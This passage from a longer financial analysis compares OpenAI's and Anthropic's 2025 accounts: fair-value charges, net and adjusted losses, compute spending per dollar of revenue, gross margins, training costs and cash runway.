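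OpenAI's charge was larger, at $41.55 billion, and came from convertible interests and a warrant liability. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a set price, so it gains value when the shares do. According to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), investors held the convertible interests instead of conventional equity until OpenAI restructured late in 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Accounting rules required OpenAI to treat the interests as liabilities and revalue them as its valuation rose.

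The $41.55 billion charge arose because the old interests became more valuable while they still counted as liabilities. Zitron wrote that the conversion from nonprofit to for-profit led to the loss, which is slightly misleading because it suggests that the conversion itself cost that much. Once such interests become ordinary shares, the revaluations stop, as they do after step 4 in the example. The Financial Times's source therefore did not expect the charge to recur, although any warrants that OpenAI still treats as liabilities would need further revaluation.

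OpenAI's valuation also rose in 2024, yet its financing and fair-value items together cost only $0.06 billion that year. A gain elsewhere may have offset a charge, or the accounts may have treated the interests differently, but Zitron's figures don't show why the total was so small.

Reports also differ on the size of the charge. The Financial Times put it at roughly $30 billion, while the documents show $41.55 billion. *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*, by 赵 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives both numbers and explains that the $30 billion covers only investors' interests, while the larger figure also includes the warrants. On that reading, the warrants would account for about $11.5 billion. The $30 billion could instead be the part of the charge left after deducting outside holders' share. $41.55 billion is the figure to use because the accounts are the better source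 for the total.

### From OpenAI's operating loss to its attributable loss

OpenAI's path from one loss to the other has four steps:

| OpenAI, 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | 20.92 |
| Add the fair-value charge | 41.55 |
| Subtract the net gain on interest and other items | 2.12 |
| **Whole net loss** | **60.35** |
| Subtract the loss assigned to "noncontrolling members capital" | 17.87 |
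| Subtract the loss assigned to "redeemable noncontrolling interests" | 3.95 |
| **Net loss attributable to the company** | **38.53** |

The $2.12 billion gain is the amount needed to make the other figures add up. Zitron mentioned interest income and interest expense among the minor factors but gave no amounts.

Outside holders bore $21.82 billion, or 36%, of the loss, compared with 42% in 2024. The accounts reduce the recorded value of their stakes by that amount, but the holders did not pay OpenAI this money. The rest of the loss reduces the equity of OpenAI's own owners. The owners of a limited liability company are usually called "members", so the $17.87 billion probably belongs to people and firms with stakes in such a company below OpenAI's parent. "Redeemable" normally means that holders can require a buyback under certain conditions.

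Removing the non-cash charge of $41.55 billion from the published loss of $38.53 billion wrongly gives a profit of $3.02 billion, for a company whose operating costs exceeded its revenue by $20.92 billion. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Spent $34 Billion in 2025 Against $13 Billion in Revenue* (2026) could easily lead readers to make this mistake, because it gives both numbers in one sentence and leaves out the outside holders.

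The subtraction is wrong because it removes the whole charge from a loss that includes only part of it. Suppose a group loses $100, of which $70 is a fair-value charge, and outside holders bear 40% of each part of the loss. The attributable loss is $60. Subtracting the full $70 gives a false profit of $10. But outside holders bear $28 of the charge, so the $60 includes only $42 of it. Without the charge, the attributable loss is $18.

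For OpenAI, it is safest to subtract the fair-value charges from the whole net loss. Subtracting $41.55 billion in charges from the $60.35 billion net loss leaves $18.80 billion, which is the operating loss less the $2.12 billion gain. The same calculation for Anthropic leaves about $8 billion. Without the fair-value charges, OpenAI's net loss was about 2.4 times Anthropic's, close to the ratio of 2.6 for operating losses.

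Calculating the attributable loss without the charge requires knowing how OpenAI divided the charge among its holders. If outside holders bore 36% of the charge, the same share they bore of the overall loss, the attributable loss without it would be $12.0 billion. But their actual share of the charge may have been different, because different classes of holder can have different rights and the conversion changed who held what during the year.

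### The adjusted loss of about $8 billion

The Financial Times also reported a much smaller loss for OpenAI, about $8 billion. According to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026), this figure excludes the charge on investors' interests and other non-cash expenses, including stock-based compensation and Microsoft computing credits. The Energy Mag and 赵 describe it the same way. All three rely on the Financial Times, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the number.

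Microsoft provided part of its investment in OpenAI as credit for its cloud service. When OpenAI uses that credit to train a model, it books the cost of the computing but pays no cash. Leaving out that cost is reasonable when estimating how much cash OpenAI needed, but it understates what OpenAI's products cost, because OpenAI used the computing and had given Microsoft a stake in return for the credit.

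The published figures do not allow anyone to reproduce the $8 billion. It isn't even clear which loss the calculation starts from, and the size of the missing items depends heavily on the answer:

| Starting point, $ billion | Loss | Loss without the fair-value charge | Other exclusions needed to reach 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | 20.92 | 20.92 | 12.9 |
| Whole net loss | 60.35 | 18.80 | 10.8 |
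| Attributable net loss, with a charge of about 30 | 38.53 | about 8.5 | about 0.5 |

In the last row, $38.5 billion less $30 billion is only half a billion dollars above the published answer. That difference would have to cover OpenAI's stock-based compensation, Microsoft credits and everything else for the whole year. This is hard to believe, because Anthropic's stock-based compensation and charitable gifts came to about $2.3 billion in just the first half of 2026. The calculation more likely starts from one of the larger losses and removes $11 billion to $13 billion of other non-cash costs.

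An earlier projection gives some support to this reading. Fortune (2025) reported in November that OpenAI expected 2025 sales of $13 billion, spending of roughly $22 billion and a loss of $9 billion. The sales forecast was almost exactly right, but operating costs in the audited accounts were $12 billion higher than the projected spending. Although OpenAI may have overspent, the projection more likely left out most non-cash costs, because an adjusted loss of $8 billion on $13.07 billion of revenue implies about $21 billion of remaining costs, close to the projected $22 billion. This makes the adjusted figure plausible as a rough measure of cash losses, but it doesn't show which costs were excluded.

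Some outlets mislabeled the $8 billion. TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology news site, called it the "actual operating loss", and 赵 used an equivalent Chinese phrase but later correctly gave the operating loss as $20.9 billion. The fair-value charge was never part of the operating loss, so removing it can't reduce that loss.

The wrong label matters because Anthropic's operating loss was $8.06 billion, so the two companies appear to have lost about the same amount in 2025. But Anthropic's figure includes stock-based compensation and all its computing costs, while OpenAI's excludes stock-based compensation and the computing it obtained with Microsoft's credits. Anthropic's adjusted operating income isn't a good match for the $8 billion either, because it doesn't adjust for computing credits.

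### Loss per dollar of revenue

OpenAI had 2.9 times Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so one would expect it to lose more in total. Dividing each company's operating loss by its revenue for the same year adjusts for size and gives the loss per dollar of revenue. Adding one dollar to that figure gives operating costs per dollar of revenue.

| Per dollar of revenue | OpenAI 2024 | OpenAI 2025 | Anthropic 2024 | Anthropic 2025 |
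|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | $2.37 | $1.60 | $7.72 | $1.76 |
| Operating costs | $3.37 | $2.60 | $8.72 | $2.76 |

In 2025 Anthropic lost far less than OpenAI in total but 16 cents more per dollar of revenue. That difference is small, since Anthropic would have matched OpenAI's ratio if its $12.65 billion in costs had been about $0.7 billion lower.

Anthropic reports cloud sales gross, which makes its loss per dollar of revenue look slightly smaller than if it reported them net, as OpenAI does. If net reporting cut Anthropic's revenue by 6 to 10%, as Axios's source estimated, its loss per dollar would rise to between $1.87 and $1.95. Anthropic lost more per dollar than OpenAI on either basis, possibly by as much as 35 cents.

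Both companies improved from 2024 to 2025, Anthropic by much more. This is partly because Anthropic started with very little revenue. A company has to pay to train a model before it can sell access to it, and Anthropic had only $386 million of sales in 2024 to set against such costs. Comparing the changes between the two years reduces the effect of this low starting point. Anthropic's operating loss grew by $5.08 billion while its revenue grew by $4.20 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with $1.21 of extra loss. OpenAI's figure was $1.30. Anthropic did slightly better on this measure, but neither company's new revenue came close to covering its new costs.

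The Deep Dive reported that OpenAI "spent $2.37 to generate every dollar of revenue" in 2024 and $1.60 in 2025, but those figures are its operating losses per dollar of revenue. OpenAI spent $3.37 per dollar in 2024 and $2.60 in 2025. If it had spent only $1.60 per dollar in 2025, its operating loss would have been $7.8 billion instead of $20.92 billion. The closeness of that figure to the adjusted loss of $8 billion is a coincidence. The article's conclusion that OpenAI became more efficient still holds, since both ratios fell. ProPakistani correctly describes the operating loss as 237% of revenue in 2024 and 160% in 2025.

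Confusing the two ratios can also make a company look as if it beat its own forecast. Fortune calculated from OpenAI's projection that the company would spend about $1.69 per dollar of revenue in 2025 ($22 billion divided by $13 billion). Comparing that with The Deep Dive's $1.60, which is the loss per dollar of revenue, makes it look as if OpenAI spent a little less than planned. Audited spending was $2.60 per dollar of revenue, though the projection probably counted fewer kinds of cost.

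### What stock-based compensation does to the operating losses

Stock-based compensation is an expense that uses no cash, so it makes both companies' operating losses larger than the cash they lost by running their businesses. The operating losses would be the same if the companies had paid staff the full value of their shares in cash.

There is an argument for including share-based pay when comparing the two companies' losses. If one of them pays more in shares and less in salary, excluding shares makes it look cheaper to run, even if its staff cost just as much.

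Neither Zitron's report on the leaked accounts nor Nolan's on Anthropic's prospectus gives stock-based compensation for 2025. Companies normally list it in the cash-flow statement, so readers can look for Anthropic's figure in its registration statement, but OpenAI's remains unpublished.

Anthropic's expenses put an upper limit on its stock-based compensation. Compute and infrastructure took $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Dina. If that line contains no staff pay, stock-based compensation cannot have exceeded the remaining $5.3 billion. Excluding it, Anthropic's operating loss would still have been at least $2.7 billion, or about 60 cents per dollar of revenue. The loss was probably much larger than that, because the $5.3 billion also had to cover salaries, marketing and many other expenses. Nolan's account of the quarterly margins supports this, since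 Anthropic reported a negative adjusted operating margin of 13% for the first quarter of 2026 and much larger negative margins for all the quarters before it.

No similar limit is available for OpenAI, because its accounts spread staff costs across research, marketing, administration and the cost of serving customers. The adjusted loss suggests $11 billion to $13 billion of non-cash costs, which would include stock-based compensation but also Microsoft's credits and perhaps other items such as depreciation (the yearly share of the cost of equipment).

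The timing of share awards could also distort the comparison. Many private US companies grant shares that staff receive only if the company goes public or is acquired, and they record no expense for these awards until then. If either company had many such awards outstanding in 2025, its operating loss for that year understates its staff costs.

### The case for each measure

Zitron judged OpenAI by its attributable net loss of $38.53 billion, which he called "astronomical, and far higher than most believed it would be". He doubted that the company could find a way to become sustainable. There is a case for using this number, because it comes from audited accounts and includes every cost. It is also harder to understate than an adjusted loss, because OpenAI's managers did not choose what to exclude.

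The usual reply is that most of a net loss like this uses no cash and reflects a rise in the company's value. PitchBook, a firm that collects data on private companies, took this view of Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss in the first half of 2026. Its analyst distinguished the valuation charges from the costs of running the business (EconoTimes, *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put "loss" in quotation marks and attributed it to a rise in the stock that forced a revaluation of the notes, which he considered already converted in practice.

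The reply is correct about the fair-value charge, and it weakens Zitron's point about how fast OpenAI's losses grew, since the operating loss rose more slowly than revenue. But his broader worry doesn't depend on the charge. Even if most of the net loss is non-cash, OpenAI may not be able to afford the rest. Its operating loss was still 1.6 times its revenue, and even the adjusted loss of about $8 billion was 61% of revenue.

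The fair-value charge still matters to shareholders because it reflects part of what the financing cost them. In the invented example, the lender paid $100 million for shares that were later worth $300 million, and the other owners now hold a smaller part of the company. But the number of new shares shows this dilution more directly than the charge does, and it also shows dilution from ordinary share sales.

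The charge is a poor measure of performance. If Anthropic's valuation had stayed flat in 2025, its net loss would have been about $34 billion smaller, even though a flat valuation would normally mean investors had become less optimistic about its growth. Ranking the companies by net loss therefore partly penalises whichever had more convertible financing outstanding when its value rose.

For someone who still wants a figure that includes everything, OpenAI's whole net loss of $60.35 billion is the closest match for Anthropic's $41.97 billion, because both cover the entire business that the parent controls. The attributable loss measures only the part of the loss that fell on OpenAI's own owners, so it is more useful to people valuing their shares. It is also the only measure by which Anthropic lost more in 2025, and only because it excludes the $21.82 billion that OpenAI's accounts assign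 to other holders.

Operating loss has weaknesses too. It excludes interest, which is a significant cost for a company that borrows heavily, and it counts research on future models against the current year's sales. A company could reduce its operating loss immediately by cancelling its next model, but doing so would probably damage its business. These problems affect both companies in broadly the same way, unlike the fair-value charges and the deduction for outside holders.

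Garfinkle thought the figures for OpenAI's operating loss looked bad by any normal standard but added little to what readers already knew. She wrote that they looked especially bad beside Anthropic, whose losses were then unknown. Anthropic's later disclosures do not support that contrast for 2025. Anthropic's operating loss was much smaller than OpenAI's because the company was much smaller, but it was slightly larger relative to revenue.

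## Comparing what each company spent its money on

OpenAI groups its costs by purpose and Anthropic mostly by what the money bought, so most lines in one company's accounts have no counterpart in the other's. OpenAI divides the costs of staff and chips among categories according to the work they do, while Anthropic reports personnel and compute as separate lines. The marketing lines can't be compared directly because only OpenAI's includes sales staff. Total operating costs are comparable, and OpenAI's were 2.7 times Anthropic's on 2.9 times the revenue. Within that total, compute is the only large item that outsiders can roughly reconstruct for both companies.

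### OpenAI's $34 billion

| OpenAI | 2024, $ billion | 2025, $ billion | Growth | 2025 cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5-fold | $1.47 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 2.8-fold | $0.57 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2-fold | $0.44 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.7-fold | $0.12 |
| **Total** | 12.48 | 33.98 | 2.7-fold | $2.60 |

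Research and development made up more than half of OpenAI's costs and exceeded its revenue, so the company would have lost money in 2025 even if it had spent nothing on serving customers or advertising.

Sales and marketing was OpenAI's only expense line that grew faster than its revenue, which rose 3.5-fold. OpenAI spent $5.73 billion on it, more than Anthropic's entire revenue for the year. The leaked totals don't break this spending down. It probably includes advertising and the salaries and shares given to sales staff. Some software companies also count the cost of serving people on free plans as sales and marketing.

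About half of the $34 billion consisted of charges from Microsoft. Zitron found them under all four headings:

| OpenAI, 2025, $ billion | Total | Charged by Microsoft | Microsoft's share | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 19.18 | 10.59 | 55% | 8.59 |
| Cost of revenue | 7.50 | 6.05 | 81% | 1.45 |
| Sales and marketing | 5.73 | 0.53 | 9% | 5.20 |
| General and administrative | 1.57 | 0.04 | 3% | 1.53 |
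| **Total** | 33.98 | 17.21 | 51% | 16.77 |

These are expenses for the year, which may differ from the cash OpenAI paid. It still owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of December. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Microsoft is both OpenAI's largest compute supplier and one of its investors, so the prices may differ from those an unconnected customer would pay.

### Anthropic's $12.65 billion

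Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, or 58% of its operating costs. Dina describes this as three times the 2024 figure, which implies about $2.4 billion for 2024. Josh You gives $433 million for 2023 in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, so this spending grew about 17-fold in two years.

The remaining $5.32 billion is harder to break down. The one 2025 personnel figure in press coverage of the filing is $489 million for the third quarter, which Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, takes from TechRadar. A split by half-year helps, using the first-half operating loss of $2.1 billion that Parekh gives and the first-half compute bill of $2.334 billion from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026):

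| Anthropic, 2025, $ billion | First half | Second half | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 5.00 | 7.33 |
| All other operating costs | 0.9 | 4.4 | 5.32 |
| Revenue | 1.16 | 3.42 | 4.585 |

(The second half is the year minus the first half. "All other operating costs" is what remains after compute.)

Compute spending slightly more than doubled from the first half of the year to the second, while all other spending rose almost fivefold. Hiring can't explain most of the increase in non-compute spending. Even if personnel costs doubled from the third quarter to the fourth, which is a generous assumption, they would have totaled only about $1.5 billion in the second half, leaving $2.9 billion in other non-compute spending.

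A legal settlement is probably a large part of the gap. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Companies normally book such a cost once it is probable and they can estimate it. Anthropic's non-compute costs in 2024 and in the first half of 2025 were too small to include the settlement, so it most likely booked the cost in the second half of 2025. If cloud marketplace fees were 6 to 10% of revenue, as Axios's source estimated, they would add roughly $0.3 billion to $0.5 billion for the year.

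If Anthropic booked the whole settlement in 2025, excluding it would reduce the company's operating loss from $1.76 to about $1.43 per dollar of revenue. OpenAI lost $1.60, so Anthropic may look less efficient on this measure only because of the lawsuit. OpenAI's costs could also include one-off items, but the four totals come without notes that would identify them.

Before the filing, Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, used December 2025 reporting by The Information to estimate Anthropic's expenses for the year at $9.7 billion, including $6.8 billion for compute. The compute figure in the S-1 was only 8% higher. Nearly all of the remaining error was in other costs, which Epoch AI put at $2.9 billion. Epoch AI started from a projected loss that excluded depreciation, and such projections often also exclude share-based pay and legal settlements.

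### Compute per dollar of revenue

Compute spending divided by revenue is the closest thing to a common measure of the two companies' costs. Anthropic spent $1.60 on compute for each dollar of revenue in 2025, down from roughly $6.30 in 2024. Its S-1 reports the inverse, revenue per dollar of compute, which was 63 cents in 2025. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes this as a number the company is focused on improving.

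OpenAI's accounts don't list compute spending separately, so the best available estimate is the Microsoft charges, which come to $1.32 per dollar of revenue. This estimate has two serious faults, one that makes it too high and one that makes it too low.

Some of the Microsoft charges may be for revenue sharing rather than compute. OpenAI has an agreement to share revenue with Microsoft, and those payments could well be part of the $6.05 billion in cost of revenue. Press reports have usually put the rate at 20%. If OpenAI owed 20% of all its 2025 revenue and booked it among these charges, $2.6 billion of the total was revenue sharing, and the remaining compute comes to $1.12 per dollar.

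The Microsoft charges also exclude every other supplier. OpenAI rented capacity from CoreWeave and Oracle in 2025, and the leaked figures don't show how much it spent there. Adding all research and development to all cost of revenue gives $2.04 per dollar, but that is certainly too high as a measure of compute because it includes researchers' pay.

| 2025 | $ billion | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
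| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure | 7.33 | $1.60 |
| OpenAI, Microsoft charges less a 20% revenue share | 14.6 | $1.12 |
| OpenAI, all Microsoft charges | 17.2 | $1.32 |
| OpenAI, all research and development plus cost of revenue | 26.7 | $2.04 |

Anthropic probably spent somewhat more on compute per dollar of revenue than OpenAI did, but the ranking isn't certain because Anthropic's figure of $1.60 lies inside OpenAI's range. To match it, OpenAI would have needed about $20.9 billion of compute, including between $3.7 billion and $6.3 billion from suppliers other than Microsoft, depending on how much of the Microsoft total was revenue sharing. That is possible, especially at the lower end, but OpenAI's research and serving costs outside Microsoft were only $10 billion, and they included salaries and staff shares.

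A rough check supports the Microsoft total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, and You finds that OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year. Dividing $50 billion by three gives about $17 billion for 2025, or $1.28 per dollar of revenue. Plans change and growth is uneven, so this shows only that the Microsoft total is in a sensible range.

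Anthropic's gross reporting flatters it slightly here. With 6 to 10% less revenue, its compute would cost $1.70 to $1.78 per dollar.

The annual average hides a steep fall during the year. Parekh gives $2.51 of compute per dollar of revenue for the first quarter, and the nine-month total in Sacra's profile makes it possible to work out the rest by subtraction:

| Anthropic, 2025 | Revenue, $ million | Compute, $ million | Compute per dollar of revenue |
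|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 376 | 944 | $2.51 |
| Q2 | 787 | 1,390 | $1.77 |
| Q3 | 1,382 | 2,047 | $1.48 |
| Q4 | 2,040 | 2,950 | $1.45 |

Most of the improvement in Anthropic's ratio of compute spending to revenue came by the third quarter. In the fourth, compute spending grew 44% and revenue 48%, so the ratio barely moved. OpenAI's ratio probably fell during 2025 too, since its revenue doubled from the first half to the second, but there are no quarterly cost figures to confirm this. If it did fall, comparing Anthropic's fourth quarter with OpenAI's full year would be unfair to OpenAI.

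A company could lower both this ratio and its operating loss by cutting research on future models, so a low ratio is not always a good sign. The ratio also doesn't show how much computing each dollar bought. According to Forlini, Anthropic spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD using software that took years to build, and the company says this keeps costs down. If so, Anthropic may have got more computing for its money than OpenAI, but neither company's accounts include a price per unit of computing.

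### Gross margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. OpenAI's cost of revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025, which left $5.57 billion, a gross margin of 43%, up from 28% in 2024. This suggests that selling access to existing models was profitable, and becoming more so, before counting research, marketing and administration.

The 43% margin depends on how OpenAI categorized its spending. Each $1 billion moved from another category into cost of revenue would lower the margin by almost eight percentage points.

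Free users are the biggest reason to doubt the 43% margin, because every answer they get uses compute. If OpenAI counts that compute as a cost of revenue, the 43% understates its margin on paying customers. If, hypothetically, free users accounted for a third of that cost, the margin on paying customers alone would be 62%. If OpenAI instead treats free use as a marketing expense, the 43% leaves out part of the cost of running the product.

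Only $0.53 billion of the Microsoft charges fell under sales and marketing. Even if that was all for free users, moving it into cost of revenue would lower the gross margin only to 39%. So unless other suppliers ran much of the free service, OpenAI did not record a large part of its cost under marketing. Some of the cost could still be in research and development, since companies use conversations with free users to improve their models.

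Training and serving costs are hard to separate in other ways too. The same chips can answer customers during the day and run experiments at night, so the company has to decide how to split their cost. Engineers who make a model cheaper to run are doing research that mainly benefits existing customers. At a company of this size, two honest accountants could easily differ by a billion dollars on the split.

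The lines reported from Anthropic's S-1 don't separate spending on serving customers from spending on training. Treating the whole compute bill as a cost of revenue would give a gross margin of minus 60%, which is clearly wrong as a measure of what Anthropic earns on its customers. Sacra likewise notes that the compute ratio includes spending beyond customer requests.

The nearest match comes from The Information's December 2025 reporting, as cited by Epoch AI. The Information reported a 40% gross margin for Anthropic in 2025, from which Epoch AI inferred $2.7 billion of compute for serving customers. The Information also put training at $4.1 billion. Together these are $0.53 billion less than the compute cost in the S-1. Anthropic's margin was about 41% if the missing amount was all training, and about 30% if it was all serving.

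Anthropic books marketplace fees as an expense. If the 40% margin excluded them, including them would lower it by another six to ten points. OpenAI's margin was therefore probably a little higher than Anthropic's in 2025, but a difference of a few points isn't meaningful when one figure comes from an audited cost line and the other from a projection reported second-hand in the press.

### Whether Anthropic trains its models more cheaply

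Anthropic has a reputation for spending much less than OpenAI to train its models. SaaStr (2026), a website for founders of software companies, called the gap the "most underreported number in AI" and estimated it at roughly fourfold.

Confidential financial documents reported by the Wall Street Journal in spring 2026 give the companies' own projections for around 2028, rather than their 2025 results. OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion on compute that year, while Anthropic expected its training costs to peak at about $30 billion. As SaaStr presents them, the two figures cover different things, since compute can include serving customers and training costs do not. Forecasts three years out also reflect each company's ambitions as much as its costs, so a lower figure doesn't show that a company uses its chips more efficiently.

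The best available comparison for 2025 is between the $10.59 billion that Microsoft charged OpenAI for research and the $4.1 billion that The Information reported Anthropic spent on training. On those numbers, OpenAI spent 2.6 times as much. The true multiple is higher, because OpenAI also trained models on other suppliers' chips. But a fourfold gap is hard to believe. OpenAI would have had to spend $16.4 billion on research compute, leaving only $2.8 billion of its research and development line for everything else, including researchers' pay and shares, at a company known for some of the highest pay in the industry.

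Anthropic spent much less on training in total, but its revenue was also about a third of OpenAI's. Anthropic spent about 89 cents on training per dollar of revenue. OpenAI spent at least 81 cents, and would have matched Anthropic with only $1.1 billion of research compute from suppliers other than Microsoft. The 2025 figures therefore don't support SaaStr's claim that Anthropic is far ahead in revenue per dollar of training, though the claim may have been true by the following spring.

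SaaStr also wrote in April 2026 that both companies would be close to operating profit without training costs. This was not true of Anthropic in 2025. It would still have lost about $4 billion, though part of that was the probable legal settlement. OpenAI would have lost about $10 billion without its research charges from Microsoft. Its loss falls to $1.7 billion only if its entire research and development budget, including salaries, is excluded.

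The simplest explanation for Anthropic's lower training bill is that it used less computing. Epoch AI judges that it was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025". The lower bill doesn't show whether Anthropic is better at training. Testing that would require knowing what each company spent to reach a given level of ability, including on failed experiments, and neither company's accounts break out spending by model.

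The companies disagree about whether Anthropic's lower spending was a strength. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast in February 2026 that "we're spending somewhat less than some of the other players", and presented this as responsible. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, reports that OpenAI was citing the same gap to investors as a reason to prefer OpenAI, and argues that Anthropic had underestimated how fast demand would grow. Amodei's "somewhat less" fits the 2025 accounts better than the fourfold gap that others have drawn from the forecasts.

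## Reading cash and spending commitments

A company fails when it can't pay its bills. It can lose money for years if investors keep supplying cash, while a profitable company can fail within weeks if its customers pay late. An unpaid supplier may cut off service or sue, and lenders can often demand early repayment once a borrower has defaulted on an obligation to someone else. According to Franzen, Anthropic warns in its S-1 that missing certain payments could trigger defaults under its other agreements. OpenAI's $41.55 billion fair-value charge could not have had that effect because it didn't require OpenAI to pay anyone.

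### From operating loss to cash burn

Suppose an AI company has $100 million of revenue and $220 million of operating costs (all figures invented):

| Invented company | $ million |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | −120 |
| Shares given to staff, which use no cash | +40 |
| Depreciation of equipment bought in earlier years | +10 |
| Increase in bills not yet paid | +25 |
| Customers' payments for next year's service | +15 |
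| Deposit paid for next year's data centre space | −10 |
| **Operating cash flow** | **−40** |
| Equipment bought this year | −20 |
| **Cash burn, including equipment** | **−60** |

The company lost $120 million but used only half that much cash. Some of that difference is temporary. The company never has to pay cash for the staff shares, but it must pay the $25 million of bills, probably within a few months, and still serve the customers who paid early. While a company grows, new unpaid bills and advance payments tend to replace the old ones. If growth stops, this cash benefit disappears. Anthropic attributed part of its positive cash flow in early 2026 to the timing of customer receipts and vendor payments, according to Franzen.

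### Cash at the end of 2025

OpenAI ended 2025 with about $25 billion in cash, based on Zitron's report that cash made up almost half of its assets of just over $50 billion. Anthropic had $20.28 billion in cash, cash equivalents and short-term investments, according to Dina. Although OpenAI had more cash, it equalled only about nine months of the company's 2025 operating costs, compared with 19 months for Anthropic.

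Anthropic's figure includes short-term investments, such as government bills that mature within a year, but OpenAI's may not, so some of OpenAI's other assets could be nearly as good as cash. Counting them can't reverse the comparison, because OpenAI would have needed about $54 billion to cover 19 months of costs, more than all its assets.

OpenAI also owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year, about 15% of its cash. That equals 77 days of Microsoft's charges at the average 2025 rate, and fewer at the higher rate OpenAI had probably reached by December. Large companies often give each other 60 to 90 days to pay, so the debt isn't a sign that OpenAI was struggling.

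### The November 2025 forecasts and the results

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported forecasts that both companies had given investors. OpenAI expected to burn about $9 billion in 2025 on $13 billion of sales (69% of sales), and Anthropic almost $3 billion on $4.2 billion (71%). *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025), which covers the same report, likewise says the two burned cash at similar rates relative to revenue.

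| 2025, $ billion | OpenAI forecast | OpenAI result | Anthropic forecast | Anthropic result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13 | 13.07 | 4.2 | 4.585 |
| Cash burn | about 9 | about 8 (estimate) | almost 3 | probably higher |
| Operating loss | – | 20.92 | – | 8.06 |

OpenAI's $9 billion forecast and its $20.92 billion operating loss can both be right, because the forecast probably left out non-cash costs such as staff shares and computing bought with Microsoft's credits. Unpaid bills may explain more of the $11.9 billion gap. The debt to Microsoft could account for up to $3.64 billion, but only if OpenAI had owed Microsoft nothing a year earlier. Annual subscriptions paid in advance and interest on OpenAI's cash would also account for part of the gap. OpenAI has not published the amounts.

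It probably matters little whether the $9 billion includes equipment, because OpenAI rents most of its computing. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's capital spending was only $46 million in the first quarter of 2026.

OpenAI's actual burn seems to have been slightly below the forecast. The closest published figure is the Financial Times's adjusted loss of about $8 billion, which some press accounts describe as cash burn. It only approximates burn, because removing non-cash costs from a loss doesn't correct for unpaid bills or advance payments. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s First Half Results* that the company burned $2.5 billion in the first six months. If the full-year total was $8 billion to $9 billion, OpenAI burned $5.5 billion to $6.5 billion in the second half, more than twice as much as in the first.

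Anthropic's forecast is harder to reconcile with its accounts. Its revenue beat the forecast by 9%, but its compute bill alone exceeded that revenue by $2.7 billion. If it had burned just under $3 billion, as forecast, it would have had almost no cash for salaries, marketing and everything else unless it had postponed large bills or collected a lot of money in advance. Some of its other costs did use little cash that year, such as the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which it agreed to pay in instalments. Even so, Anthropic probably burned more than it had forecast.

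Before the filing, Epoch AI estimated expenses of $9.7 billion, which implies a loss of about $5 billion and is a more believable guide. The cash-flow statement in Anthropic's S-1 gives the exact operating cash flow for 2025, but press coverage has focused on 2026. OpenAI has not published its cash-flow statement.

### How long the cash would have lasted

Dividing cash by annual burn gives a company's runway, the time until its money runs out. The calculation assumes that burn stays constant and that the company raises no new funding.

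| End of 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, $ billion | about 25 | 20.28 |
| Years at the forecast burn (about 9 and 3) | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Years at the estimated burn (about 8 and 5) | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Years at the operating loss (20.92 and 8.06) | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Anthropic had the longer runway in every row, by one to four years. The last row understates both companies' runways because it counts non-cash costs as cash spending.

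*OpenAI, adding it up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) used OpenAI's operating loss to estimate a runway of about one year. The operating loss overstates how fast OpenAI used cash in 2025, but the estimate is a reasonable guide to 2026. The essay gives a projected burn of $25 billion to $27 billion for 2026, about three times the 2025 level, and at that rate OpenAI's cash at the end of 2025 would also have lasted about a year. The runway was short mainly because OpenAI planned to spend much more in 2026.

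Both companies then raised far more than they had held in December. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank in February, and the round closed at $122 billion in March. Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). By 30 September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The balances at the end of 2025 therefore help show how much each company needed its next funding round, but not its financial position today.

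Forecasts for later years have been much less reliable than those for 2025. In November 2025 OpenAI expected to burn $115 billion through 2029. Within months it had added $111 billion to its forecast, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. Anthropic expected its burn to fall to about a third of revenue in 2026, but its operations generated cash in the first half of that year.

### What Anthropic's commitment totals count

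A contract to buy computing in 2028 usually appears in the notes to a company's 2026 accounts, not on its balance sheet, because the supplier hasn't delivered anything yet and the company doesn't owe a debt. OpenAI could therefore report no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities in March 2026 while having about $665 billion of purchase commitments. This is normal accounting for services ordered but not yet received, though Dina calls OpenAI's balance sheet "suspiciously clean".

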